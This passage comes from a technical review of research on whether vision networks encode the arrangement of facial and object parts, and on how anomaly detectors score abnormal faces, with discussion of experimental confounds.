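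Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 pictures in 16 categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid mainly disrupts the overall arrangement, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up the contours of individual parts.

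A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture and 83% after the coarse shuffle, but only 28% after the fine shuffle. After the fine shuffle, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, while people and a CLIP model both kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that training can greatly reduce this reliance.

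The comparison between 80% and 28% is imperfect because the two disruptions were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter with nearly the same settings as the one used left about 52% of the texture, whereas the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between tiles, which they acknowledge might themselves affect a network. They also chose most of the pictures from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently.

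Their case against a fixed bias is more convincing, because networks relied on each kind of information to different degrees depending on the data. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures lost much more accuracy without texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, and most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour. So the engineer can't tell what information her network uses just from knowing that it is convolutional.

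Local shape would be a better basis for her classifier than texture, since an eye has a distinctive outline. But a network that detects eyes by their outline may still have no information about where eyes belong. Recognising scrambled objects doesn't show that a network lacks this information. The basic ResNet-50 could still name most objects after the coarse shuffle moved their parts, but people also kept 97% of their accuracy on the same pictures, and they know how the parts of an animal or a car fit together. A test of that knowledge therefore has to be about the arrangement itself.

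## Tests on faces with parts removed, swapped or moved

Anyone can see that something is wrong with a face whose mouth is above its eyes, even though no part is missing. A classifier might not react to it at all. Suppose a network has one detector for each part of a face and uses only the strongest response of each, wherever in the picture it occurs. Its evidence for a face is then

$$s(x) = \sum_k \max_p \, a_k(x,p)$$

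where $a_k(x,p)$ is the response of the detector for part $k$ at position $p$ in picture $x$. Moving the mouth to the forehead changes where the strongest mouth response occurs but not how strong it is, so $s$ stays the same. Adding a second mouth wouldn't change it either. This network has information about which parts faces have, but none about how many there should be or where they go.

Psychologists call the spatial arrangement of a face's parts its configuration. The engineer's classifier is poorly suited to testing configuration, because "complete" is a correct answer for a face that has all its parts, even if they are in the wrong places. Researchers have instead measured how a network's internal activity changes when a face changes, or have used networks that do a different task, such as recognising individual people.

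### Moving a feature or replacing it

Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, compared changes to the spacing of a face's features with changes to the features themselves. They used frontal photographs of 144 women, altering 48 of the faces and using the other 96 as donors of eyes and mouths. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down, until the difference was just noticeable. To change the features, they replaced the eyes or the mouth with those from one of two donors and blended the edges. This gave eight versions of each of the 48 faces.

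They then compared altered versions with each other rather than with the original. One pair might show the same woman with her eyes moved inward in one picture and outward in the other, and another pair might show her with a different donor's mouth in each. Because both pictures in a pair went through the same kind of editing, any trace of it would tend to appear in both and contribute less to the difference between them.

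The two networks had both learned to identify people, but their architectures were quite different. Each turns a face into a list of 512 numbers in its second-to-last layer. For two such lists $u$ and $v$, the researchers measured

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In both networks, changes of spacing produced larger distances than changes of features. Moving the mouth had more effect than moving the eyes, while swapping the mouth had about as much effect as swapping the eyes. The networks also largely agreed on which pairs differed most, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 192 pairs.

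To check whether the spacing changes had simply altered more of the picture, Strehle and colleagues computed the same distance on the raw pixel values. The spacing changes were somewhat larger there too. But the distances for feature changes were about the same in the pixels and in the networks, whereas those for spacing changes were clearly larger in the networks. Pixel and network distances are not on a common scale, so "about the same" means little by itself, but a difference in scale alone would have multiplied both kinds of distance by the same factor, and only the spacing distances grew. Pixel differences also predicted network differences poorly for individual pairs, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.30.

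This is good evidence that information about spacing reaches the late layers of these networks, which the parts-only model above can't explain. It doesn't establish that spacing matters more than features in general, because the researchers judged by eye how far to move each feature. Moving a mouth may not have changed the face by the same amount as replacing it.

Strehle and colleagues suggest that the training task is responsible. A network can sort pictures into chairs and tables without using small differences between chairs, but it needs small differences between faces to tell thousands of people apart. If so, the engineer's classifier would not need to learn spacing, because the distance between two eyes doesn't help it detect whether one is missing.

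### Upside-down eyes in an upright face

The Thatcher effect is another test of configuration. An upright face looks grotesque if its eyes and mouth are each turned upside down, but the same altered face looks almost normal when the whole picture is upside down. The effect is named after Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister whose photograph was first used to demonstrate it.

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned this into a measurement. For people, a normal face and its altered version look less alike when both are upright than when both are upside down. The researchers therefore computed, for each layer of a network,

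$$T = \frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}$$

where each $d$ is the distance between the normal and the altered face in that orientation. If the distances are 0.6 upright and 0.4 inverted, the index is 0.2. For raw pixels it is exactly 0, because turning both pictures over doesn't change how much they differ.

A network that processed each part separately should also score near 0, because both comparisons are between a face with upright eyes and one with inverted eyes. Turning the altered face upside down turns its eyes the right way up. A clearly positive index therefore means that the network's response to an eye depends on the rest of the face, or at least on the eye's position in the picture.

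Jacob and colleagues used 20 pairs of faces to test three networks with similar architectures but different training. In VGG-face, trained to recognise people, the index rose steadily from layer to layer and stayed high to the end. In VGG-16, trained to classify objects, it was positive in some middle and later layers but slightly negative in the last two. A VGG-16 with random weights showed no effect. Because the architectures were so similar, the differences must come mainly from training, and training on faces produced by far the strongest effect.

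Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) describe it as unresolved how far the effect is specific to faces. Their *MindSet*, a set of image collections for running psychological experiments on networks, includes words with some letters turned upside down alongside the altered faces. If networks that read text had a high index for words, the index for faces would seem to reflect long exposure to one orientation more than anything particular to faces.

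### Hiding parts of a face

Covering a part of the face shows whether a network uses it. In *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-101 on three datasets, each with about 52,000 photographs of 512 people. They set the pixels of one or more parts to zero in the test pictures. The boxes for the eyes, nose and mouth each covered 800 of the 12,544 pixels, and the box for the eyebrows covered 400. The table gives the average over the three datasets. The last column is the sum of the losses from hiding the two parts separately.

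| Hidden | Accuracy left (%) | Loss (points) | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5 | – | – |
| A random area | 80.5 | 6.0 | – |
| Nose | 72.0 | 14.5 | – |
| Mouth | 66.2 | 20.3 | – |
| Eyes | 56.4 | 30.1 | – |
| Eyebrows | 43.5 | 43.0 | – |
| Mouth and nose | 52.2 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| Eyes and nose | 41.3 | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| Eyebrows and eyes | 32.0 | 54.5 | 73.1 |
| Eyebrows and nose | 26.0 | 60.5 | 57.5 |
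| Eyes and mouth | 23.5 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| Eyebrows and mouth | 17.6 | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| All four | 8.8 | 77.8 | – |

The eyebrows mattered most, even though their box was half the size of the others. Earlier studies of people had also found eyebrows surprisingly important. But the result may depend partly on the box, because the large loss appeared only when the box replaced the eyebrows. Blurring them, even heavily, did less harm than blurring any other part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a blurred eyebrow still shows where the eyebrow is. A black bar above the eyes may also mislead the network because it resembles a heavy eyebrow. The random boxes don't rule this out, because they rarely fall in exactly that place.

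This experiment also shows that attribution maps can mislead an auditor. The maps gave the eyebrows less weight than any other part, although changing the eyebrows did the most damage.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network processes faces as wholes, because hiding two parts often reduced performance by more than the sum of the two separate losses. The averages show this pattern for three of the six pairs. For two others, the joint loss differs from the sum by about half a point, and for eyebrows and eyes it is much smaller than the sum. Even a clear excess would be weak evidence that the network is sensitive to how the parts are arranged, because a rule that ignores arrangement could also produce one. For example, a rule that recognises a person whenever at least three of four parts match would still work with one part hidden but fail with two hidden.

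A different task gives a different ranking. In *Disrupted visual input unveils the computational details of artificial neural networks*, Li and Ying (2022) trained seven convolutional networks to classify faces as East Asian or Caucasian. They tested the networks on 21 pictures in which an average Caucasian face gradually turns into an average East Asian one. The results are response curves rather than accuracies. They show the probability of the answer "Asian" for each picture, which climbs from low to high along the series if the network can do the task.

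When a black box covered the nose, none of the seven networks produced a usable curve. Six still did with the mouth covered, but only two, VGG13 and VGG16, did with both eyes covered. Of those two, only VGG16 had a curve with its midpoint close to that of people looking at complete faces. The nose was therefore essential here, although Zhang and colleagues' network could do without it more easily than any other part. The importance of a part depends on what the network has to decide, so a ranking for identity or ethnicity is weak evidence of which parts the engineer's network would use.

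Li and Ying also reversed the procedure, leaving only the eyes, the nose or the mouth visible. Almost every curve broke down, regardless of which part was visible or how large the opening was. They infer that the networks rely on information from the whole face.

The inference seems too strong. The networks had trained on complete faces, and a strip of eyes on a black background is a very unusual picture. Several of the networks' attribution maps highlighted the edge of the face, where there was nothing to see, which suggests that the networks were failing on unfamiliar input. The 30 people in the comparison judged only complete faces, so we don't know how well they would have done with one part.

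Both studies are also limited because a box over an eye hides the eye without showing that it is absent, much like the hair in the engineer's photographs. These experiments can show that a network uses eyes for some purpose, but not whether it has any information that a face should have them.

### Rearranging parts without changing them

The most direct test of the parts-only model keeps the parts and changes only their arrangement. Networks did badly on early versions of this test, which used silhouettes. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes one in which researchers took silhouettes of objects that networks had classified correctly and scrambled the spatial relations between the parts. This destroyed the overall shape but preserved many of the local edges. From this and related tests, the researchers concluded that networks use local features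 of a contour but seem to have no access to global shape.

In 2022, Baker and Elder used a simpler alteration. They cut each silhouette in two along a horizontal line, flipped one half left to right and rejoined the halves. Biscione and colleagues, who include a version of this test, report that such changes greatly reduce people's performance but typically have little effect on networks.

These findings appear to conflict with those of Strehle and colleagues, but the measurements differ. A network can give a normal bear and a flipped bear the same label even though its internal activity differs between them. The networks were also trained differently. Those in the silhouette experiments were trained to classify objects, which rarely requires distinguishing two arrangements of the same parts.

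In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out that the flipped silhouettes also have limitations. Black shapes can hide subtle differences in arrangement, and flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing. A face seen from the front is nearly symmetrical, so flipping its lower half would leave the mouth where it was.

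Doshi and colleagues designed a stricter test using pairs of pictures made from exactly the same 16 square pieces. The pieces show one animal in one order and a different animal in another, so a model that only counts local parts has no basis for telling the pictures apart. The researchers made each pair with a diffusion model. At each step of removing noise, the model estimated how to make the picture more like, for example, a wolf in the first order and an elephant in the second, and the next version combined the two estimates.

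The test has 72 pairs and nine possible animals. A model scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would do this about once in 81 pairs. The researchers tested 86 trained models, including the following.

| Model | Type of training | Pairs correct (of 72) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8 |
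| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 44 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pictures with class labels | 17 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Pictures with class labels | 12 | 16.7 |
| BagNet-33 | Class labels; sees small areas only | 4 | 5.5 |
| BagNet-9 | Class labels; sees smaller areas only | 2 | 2.8 |

The best models scored nearly as high as people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Training on captions or on unlabelled pictures helped much more than training on class labels. SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 are vision transformers of similar size and ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. The two were also trained on different pictures, so captions may not fully explain the difference. Several methods that make networks favour shape over texture, including training on pictures with altered textures, raised the anagram score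 little or not at all.

Models probably can't solve anagrams just by using the local patterns that form where two pieces meet. BagNets can combine information only within small areas, up to 33 pixels across in the largest version. They scored near chance on the task, even though the largest version classifies 61% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

An experiment on DINOv2, another vision transformer, gives more direct evidence of how a model solves the anagrams. Doshi and colleagues took one layer at a time and limited which patches of the picture could share information there. The score fell sharply when each patch could use only patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones. So the model seems to combine widely separated parts of the picture about halfway through its processing.

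A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the pictures look like black paintings on grey and a network trained on photographs might fail to recognise a painted wolf in any arrangement. For ResNet-50, a second measurement suggests that the arrangement was the problem. Doshi and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for pairs of pictures, and it stayed more similar for two pictures made of the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal, right up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, shared pieces affected the similarity only in the earlier layers, and by the last layer only the animal did.

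The parts-only model is therefore a fair approximation for some networks and clearly wrong for others. But a network that recognises a wolf from the arrangement of its parts might not respond differently when the arrangement is wrong. The anagrams don't test this because they all show well-formed animals, never a wolf with its mouth above its eyes, for example.

### Faces without facial parts

Some pictures, unlike scrambled faces, have the arrangement of a face but none of its parts. People readily see a face in a coffee stain or in the front of a car, where the headlamps look like eyes. This is called pareidolia. A network that relies on the appearance of human eyes and mouths should not detect a face in the car, but one with information about how faces are laid out might.

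Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected 5,000 such pictures from the web for *Seeing Faces in Things* and marked where the faces appear. They tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector, on the pictures, one built on the network MobileNet and the other on ResNet-50. Then they trained the detector further on different kinds of faces. The table gives average precision, which combines the share of marked faces a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. A perfect detector scores 100%.

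| Further training | MobileNet (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Human faces | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Animal faces | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Faces in things | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| Animal faces and faces in things | 36.4 | 31.7 |

Detectors trained on human faces mostly ignored the faces people see in objects such as cars. This was correct, since the detectors were meant to find people, but it indicates that what they learned about faces is tied closely to how human faces look.

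Adding animal faces to the training pictures helped much more than adding blur, noise or fog. According to Hamilton and colleagues, it closed about half of the gap between detectors trained on human faces and those trained on faces in things. The table supports this for ResNet-50, but the figure for MobileNet is closer to 30%. A plausible reason is that a frog's face and a person's face share a layout but little else, so a detector that has to find both gains less from relying on the exact appearance of the parts. The engineer could likewise add animals and drawings to her training pictures.

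Hamilton and colleagues also offer a simple model of when a random pattern looks like a face. It divides a face into four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. A face appears if each region contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If features of each kind occur at random, $\lambda$ per region on average, then a region has exactly one right feature with probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and no wrong ones with probability $e^{-3\lambda}$. For all four regions together,

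$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-\lambda} \cdot e^{-3\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

This is greatest at $\lambda = 1/4$, at about 7 in 100,000, because plain patterns have too few features to form a face and busy ones have too many in the wrong places. People who counted the faces they saw in random noise reported the most at a medium level of detail, and the detectors showed a similar peak after further training. But a second model, which compares the whole pattern with a template and has no separate features, also predicts a peak, so the experiment doesn't show that either people or detectors look for parts in regions.

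Networks that have never specialised in faces show some pareidolia too. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the last layer to separate faces from objects. The networks were more than 97% accurate on new pictures. They classified 13% to 20% of pareidolia pictures as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning pictures upside down lowered performance by 5 to 8 points for real faces but did not lower it for objects.

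The retrained last layer's success shows that features learned from objects already contain something that faces and face-like objects share. That could be the layout of a face or something simpler, such as two round dark patches side by side. Zhao and colleagues interpret the results as sensitivity to face-like configurations, but they would need to test scrambled versions of the same pictures to tell the two explanations apart. The model still classified at least 80% of the pareidolia pictures as objects, although human volunteers had checked that they looked like faces.

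### Reacting to a change and registering that it is wrong

Many of these experiments show that a network's activity changes when a face changes, but not that the network can distinguish abnormal faces from normal ones. A network that identifies people should respond differently to a woman with close-set eyes and a woman with wide-set eyes, even though neither face is abnormal.

The distance between two faces can't show which one is normal, because it is the same in both directions, $d(u,v) = d(v,u)$. The Thatcher index has the same limitation because it is calculated entirely from such distances. A high index shows that an upright face with inverted eyes is far from its normal version, but a different person's face might also be far from it. The evidence for people goes further, because they say that the altered face looks grotesque.

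To test for abnormality, researchers need a score for a single picture. They could check whether a face with its mouth above its eyes is further from all normal faces than normal faces are from one another. Detectors that score abnormality do something similar. Or they could train a probe to separate normal faces from faces with displaced eyes, then test it on faces with displaced mouths. If the probe succeeded, the network's activity would contain something like a general signal of wrong arrangement. The test would need control pictures in which each part was cut out and put back in the same place.

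These tests would be worth running on newer encoders. The studies of altered, masked and face-like pictures by Strehle, Jacob, Zhang, Li and Ying, Hamilton, Zhao and their colleagues all used convolutional networks, whereas the best scores on the anagrams came from vision transformers trained on captions or unlabelled pictures. Those transformers might well do better than VGG-16 on the Thatcher effect, but this is a guess because the anagrams show animals.

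Biscione and colleagues provide the pictures and code for such a test. In their own demonstration, they ran 15 networks, including several vision transformers and some models trained on captions, on 9 of their 30 experiments. The nine did not include the Thatcher effect, but one of them is relevant to it. It compares moving a part of an object so that its relation to another part changes, for example from below to above, with moving it so that only its coordinates change. People are more sensitive to the first kind of change, but the networks were not. Moving a mouth above the eyes is a change of the first kind, while the spacing changes that Strehle and colleagues made were of the second. So although Strehle and colleagues found that networks respond strongly to small shifts in spacing, networks may not respond especially strongly to a face with its parts in the wrong order.

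## Systems built to detect abnormal faces

Detectors of abnormal faces give each picture its own score, and many researchers train them on normal faces only.

The engineer's classifier could learn edit traces because she gave it 500 edited faces labelled "missing". A detector trained only on complete faces can't learn to associate an edit trace with a label. If it gives a face without a left eye a high abnormality score, the score must come from how that picture differs from complete faces. This makes training only on complete faces a stronger test of face knowledge than the engineer's method.

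It doesn't fully exclude edit traces, though. If none of the normal faces has a blurred patch, blur is also unusual and could raise the score by itself. The engineer would still need her edit controls, and complete faces with added blur should score about as low as untouched ones.

### Two scores for facial deformity

One common score is a face detector's confidence that a picture contains a face. The other is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. If $E$ is the network that compresses a picture $x$ and $D$ is the network that rebuilds it, the error is

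$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

that is, the squared difference between the picture and its rebuilt version, added up over all pixels. An autoencoder trained on complete faces should rebuild ordinary faces well. Given a face without a left eye, it might fill in an eye, and the difference at that spot would raise the error.

Takiddin (2022) tested both scores as a way for surgeons to measure facial deformity. The training set contained about 200,000 normal faces, all of them artificial pictures from the generator StyleGAN. The face detector was of a simple, older kind that adds up the brightness in neighbouring rectangles and compares the difference with a threshold. For example, the area around the eyes is usually darker than the upper cheeks. Its confidence at one stage of processing is a weighted sum,

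$$c(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \,\bigl(v_j(x) - \theta_j\bigr)$$

where $v_j$ is a measured brightness difference, $\theta_j$ its threshold and $\alpha_j$ a weight set in training. This detector also needed 47,500 pictures without faces, such as fruit and buildings, so only the autoencoder had purely normal training. Neither system trained on abnormal faces.

The test used 30 photographs of people with conditions such as cleft lip or facial palsy and 30 new StyleGAN faces. Eighty volunteers rated them from 1 (most deformed) to 7 (most normal). The average rating correlated at 0.96 with the detector's confidence and at 0.98 with the reconstruction error, counting a low error as normal.

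These figures have a serious confound. Every normal test face was generated by StyleGAN, which had also produced the training faces, while every abnormal one was a real photograph. The volunteers gave the abnormal faces an average rating of 3.6. If they gave all the normal faces about 6.5, a score that recorded only whether a picture came from StyleGAN would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the ratings.

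Comparisons among the 30 photographs are better evidence, because this difference can't affect them. Takiddin lists each photograph's scores, and the correlations within this group are still about 0.96 for confidence and 0.94 for reconstruction error. The detector also scored the eyes, nose and mouth separately, from 0 (abnormal) to 10 (normal). For the ten unrepaired cleft lips, the mouth always scored lowest, averaging 1.4, compared with 4.4 for the eyes. Poor photo quality alone would be unlikely to make the mouth score lowest every time.

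The scores seem to track how far a face departs from normal ones, though other differences between the photographs may still matter. Twenty-three of the 30 people were children, and the sample was too small to test the effects of age, gender or race. Producing such scores may not require much knowledge of faces, since a detector that compares the brightness of rectangles agreed with people almost as well as the autoencoder did.

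Also, confidence works as a measure of normality in only some detectors. The researchers tried two ready-made systems, and both gave the deformed faces extremely high confidence. High confidence is correct if the task is to decide whether a picture shows a human face, and the parts-only model would be highly confident too.

### Covering part of the face

Four years earlier, Bhattad, Rock and Forsyth had argued in *Detecting Anomalous Faces with 'No Peeking' Autoencoders* (2018) that plain reconstruction error is a poor sign of abnormality. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild faces well, but is not penalised for rebuilding other things well. It may therefore learn a general way of compressing pictures and reproduce an abnormal mouth as faithfully as a normal one. They call this "peeking", and support their argument mainly with example pictures.

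Peeking would be a particular problem for the engineer. Smooth skin has less detail than an eye, so a general-purpose autoencoder might rebuild it more accurately. Her face with smooth skin in place of the left eye could then score as more normal than the original.

The remedy is to cover a square of the picture and train the autoencoder to fill it in from the rest. With a test picture $Q$ and a square $b$, the error is

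$$r_b = \bigl\lvert\, \Pi_{\bar b}\bigl[D(E(\Pi_b(Q))) - Q\bigr] \bigr\rvert$$

where $\Pi_b$ blanks out the square and $\Pi_{\bar b}$ blanks out everything else. If the square covers the place where an eye should be, the network has to predict what belongs there, and smooth skin would differ from its prediction. The final score can simply be the largest error in any square, so that one badly wrong part is enough.

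In a preliminary experiment, Bhattad and colleagues trained this autoencoder on faces without glasses and treated glasses as the abnormality. They compared three descriptions of a face: the autoencoder's errors, its compressed code, and the features of a network trained to recognise people. For each description, they first trained a classifier on labelled faces with and without glasses. They then tried to detect glasses without labels, by measuring each face's distance from the average normal face, adjusted for how much normal faces vary. The table gives accuracy for the classifier and AUC for the method without labels, where 0.5 is chance.

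| Description of the face | Accuracy with labels (%) | AUC without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features for recognising people | 99.4 | 0.528 |
| Autoencoder's compressed code | 85.6 | 0.508 |
| Errors on covered squares | 93.5 | 0.925 |

The recognition features contained nearly perfect information about glasses, but glasses did not make a face stand out as unusual. So a network can contain easily readable information about a part of a face without any signal that the part is unusual.

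The main experiment used 100 strange faces, including extreme make-up, masks and digitally altered pictures. The researchers kept only images that a standard face detector accepted, which ruled out about 97% of the candidates. They then placed one strange face among ordinary ones from CelebA, the collection that had supplied the training faces. In sets of 16, their method ranked the strange face as the most abnormal about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

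They then repeated the test with ordinary photographs of celebrities from outside CelebA. The method ranked these first about 20% of the time, half as often as the strange faces but three times as often as chance. The new photographs seemed to differ slightly in resolution from CelebA's. Some of the method's success therefore came from detecting that pictures were from another source, even though it was never given a label it could link to that difference.

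### Hats, beards and grey hair

If unusual pictures score highly whether or not anything is wrong with the face, the scores should flag some groups of people more than others. Livanos and Davidson tested this in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), using about 63,000 photographs of well-known people from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They compared an autoencoder with Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map all its training pictures close to a single point and scores a picture's abnormality by its distance from that point.

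For each attribute, such as wearing a hat, they compared the share $p_a$ of people with it whom the system flagged with the share $p_{\neg a}$ of people without it:

$$\text{ratio} = \max\left(\frac{p_a}{p_{\neg a}},\; \frac{p_{\neg a}}{p_a}\right)$$

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Over 70% of the results were below 1.2, so most attributes made little difference. The table gives some of the exceptions from CelebA.

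| Attribute | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Hat | 1.65 | 5.04 |
| Beard | 3.20 | 1.27 |
| "Chubby" | 2.99 | 1.16 |
| Grey hair | 1.05 | 2.45 |
| Bald | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| Glasses | 1.60 | 1.48 |

The formula doesn't show which of the two groups the system flagged more often, but Livanos and Davidson interpret the high ratios for hats and beards as over-flagging of faces with those features. An earlier study found a similar pattern for gender. Men made up 20 of the 32 celebrity faces rated most abnormal and 11 of the 32 rated most normal.

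The two systems often flagged different people as unusual. The amount of over-flagging also varied a good deal, even for groups that the paper describes as always over-flagged. For "chubby" faces, the ratio was below 1.2 in two of the four combinations of system and dataset. If both systems had learned what a normal face is like, their results on the same photographs should have been more similar.

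Rarity only partly explains why some groups are flagged more often than others. Of four possible causes, a group's rarity had the weakest correlation with unequal flagging, and the difficulty of reconstructing its pictures had the strongest. That last correlation is almost true by definition for the autoencoder, because its score is the reconstruction error. The other two possible causes were mistakes in the attribute labels and variation outside the face. By the researchers' measure, a little over a fifth of the autoencoder's error on CelebA came from outside the face.

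A hat could score as more abnormal than a missing eye, as an invented example shows. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder is normally wrong by 0.05 per pixel. An ordinary face then has a total squared error of 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25. If the left eye is missing and the autoencoder fills one in, 200 pixels might be wrong by 0.5, raising the total to 74.5. A patterned hat might make 2,000 pixels wrong by 0.2, raising it to 100. The hat scores higher because it covers ten times the area, although its pixels are less wrong. Taking the largest error in any one square, as Bhattad and colleagues do, would help here, but the method would still flag glasses.

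So a high anomaly score from a model trained only on normal examples is good evidence that a picture is unusual, but not that the face itself is unusual. The engineer should compare faces missing an eye with her edit controls and with complete faces that have hats, beards or glasses.

### Ordinary parts in an unusual arrangement

A detector that checks small areas of a face one at a time may miss a mouth placed above the eyes, because each area can look normal on its own. The breakfast-box system of Nie and colleagues addresses this kind of abnormality by learning which things should appear in a picture and how they should be arranged, which they call a "normal world". No one has yet shown that the system works on faces, but its design would be fairly easy to adapt to them.

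The system uses DINOv2 without further training to turn each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. From 351 pictures of correctly packed boxes, it records the average and the normal variation of several things: each patch, larger regions such as quadrants and rows, and the similarity between pairs of patches or regions. The score for a new picture is

$$Q(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \frac{E_k(x) - m_k}{s_k}$$

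where $E_k$ measures how far the picture departs from normal in respect $k$, $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measure on normal pictures, and $\lambda_k$ is a weight.

The abnormal boxes in the test had either local damage or "logical" faults, meaning that the contents looked normal but were wrong in number, combination or position. The comparison system stored normal patches and found the closest match to each new patch. The table gives AUC for each kind of fault.

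| What the score uses | Logical faults | Local damage |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match among stored patches | 0.843 | 0.865 |
| One summary of the whole picture | 0.862 | 0.673 |
| Similarity between patches only | 0.843 | 0.672 |
| Similarity between regions only | 0.860 | 0.690 |
| Average content of regions only | 0.906 | 0.704 |
| Everything except regions | 0.901 | 0.711 |
| Full system | 0.928 | 0.721 |

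Patch matching was much better at finding damage, and the full system was better at finding logical faults. This supports the claim that the system responds to more than the appearance of individual patches.

The claim that it responds to relations is weaker. On their own, the two similarity measures did no better on logical faults than a single summary of the whole picture. The most useful single measure was the average content of each region, which records what usually appears in a given place. A detector could use that to detect a mouth where the eyes normally are, without any information about how mouths and eyes relate.

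The shuffling experiment doesn't separate these explanations either. Shuffling patches breaks the relations between them, but it also puts them where they don't normally occur. Most of the rise in the score came from similarity between regions, and a smaller part from patches being in the wrong place. But the system compares fixed positions in the frame, not fruit with cereal or eyes with mouths, so even its similarity measures depend on location. A more informative test would move the whole box a little to one side. The arrangement would stay the same, so a system that had learned relations between the contents should hardly react.

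The researchers also replaced the quadrants, rows and other regions with random groups of patches. If only the extra measurements mattered, random groups should have worked equally well. AUC on logical faults fell from 0.924 to an average of 0.902, about the same as with no regions. This suggests that grouping neighbouring patches helps, but the difference is small for a test with 83 logical faults and 102 normal boxes. By a rough calculation, each AUC has an uncertainty of about 0.02, although testing both versions on the same pictures makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

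The experiments support the claim that the system has information about what normally appears where in one kind of picture, and that this helps it find faults that patch matching misses. This is a more modest claim than that the system has learned a "normal world", but a face detector with this kind of information would still be an improvement on the parts-only model.

### A classifier for clinical facial features

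Doctors who diagnose genetic disorders need to know which part of a face is unusual and how. *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination* (Hellmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers for 107 standard clinical terms, such as "short nose" and the broader "abnormality of the nose". Because the classifiers learn from labelled examples of abnormal faces, they could again pick up cues that accompany an abnormality instead of the abnormality itself.

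Standard software first marks 478 points on the face and estimates their depth. The classifiers receive the positions of these points instead of the photograph, and in the best version they also receive the person's age, sex and ethnicity. Without the photograph, they can't directly use skin texture, background or compression traces, but they also lose most information about eyebrows and eyelashes. The software also places its points less accurately on faces with unusual features.

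The abnormal examples came from 1,230 photographs of 1,001 people, each with one of ten genetic disorders. Clinicians had checked the photographs for each feature. Half of the pictures for each term show the feature it describes. The mean AUC over all the terms was 0.750. The table shows the five best and five worst of the most specific terms, grouped by part of the face.

| Part | Feature | AUC | Pictures |
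|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | Short | 0.80 | 814 |
| Nose | Wide bridge | 0.80 | 800 |
| Nose | Long | 0.60 | 230 |
| Eyes | Set far apart | 0.79 | 762 |
| Eyes | Abnormally small eye | 0.58 | 66 |
| Eyes | Narrow openings | 0.55 | 152 |
| Mouth | Corners turned down | 0.78 | 512 |
| Mouth | Thin upper lip | 0.76 | 1,116 |
| Eyebrows | Joined in the middle | 0.59 | 416 |
| Whole face | "Elfin" appearance | 0.55 | 216 |

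Both mouth features were among the five best detected and the one eyebrow feature was among the five worst, but the nose and the eyes had features in each group. A short nose was among the easiest features to detect and a long nose among the hardest, although both are about length. A system with a general measure of noses should be able to detect both, so this one seems more like a set of narrow detectors whose quality depends on the number of examples. Hellmann and colleagues found that features with more training pictures had higher scores.

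The researchers controlled for some likely confounds. Clinicians first labelled each photograph without seeing the diagnosis. No person's pictures appeared in both the training and validation data. People without a disorder were chosen to match the patients as closely as possible in age, sex and ethnicity.

But those people came from a different collection, UTKFace. Any consistent difference between the collections in camera distance, head position or expression would move the points and could help separate these people from the patients. The problem is smaller for specific features, because up to half of the negative examples could be patients who lacked the feature. For the broadest term, "abnormality of the face", every positive example came from the patient database and every negative one from UTKFace. The best scores, about 0.89, were for broad terms. The researchers attribute this to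 larger samples and more general patterns, but a difference between the collections could also have contributed.

The personal details could be another cue. The system enters −1 when a detail is missing, and some patient records are less complete than others. If details are missing more often for patients than for the comparison group, the system could use −1 to help identify patients, whatever their faces look like.

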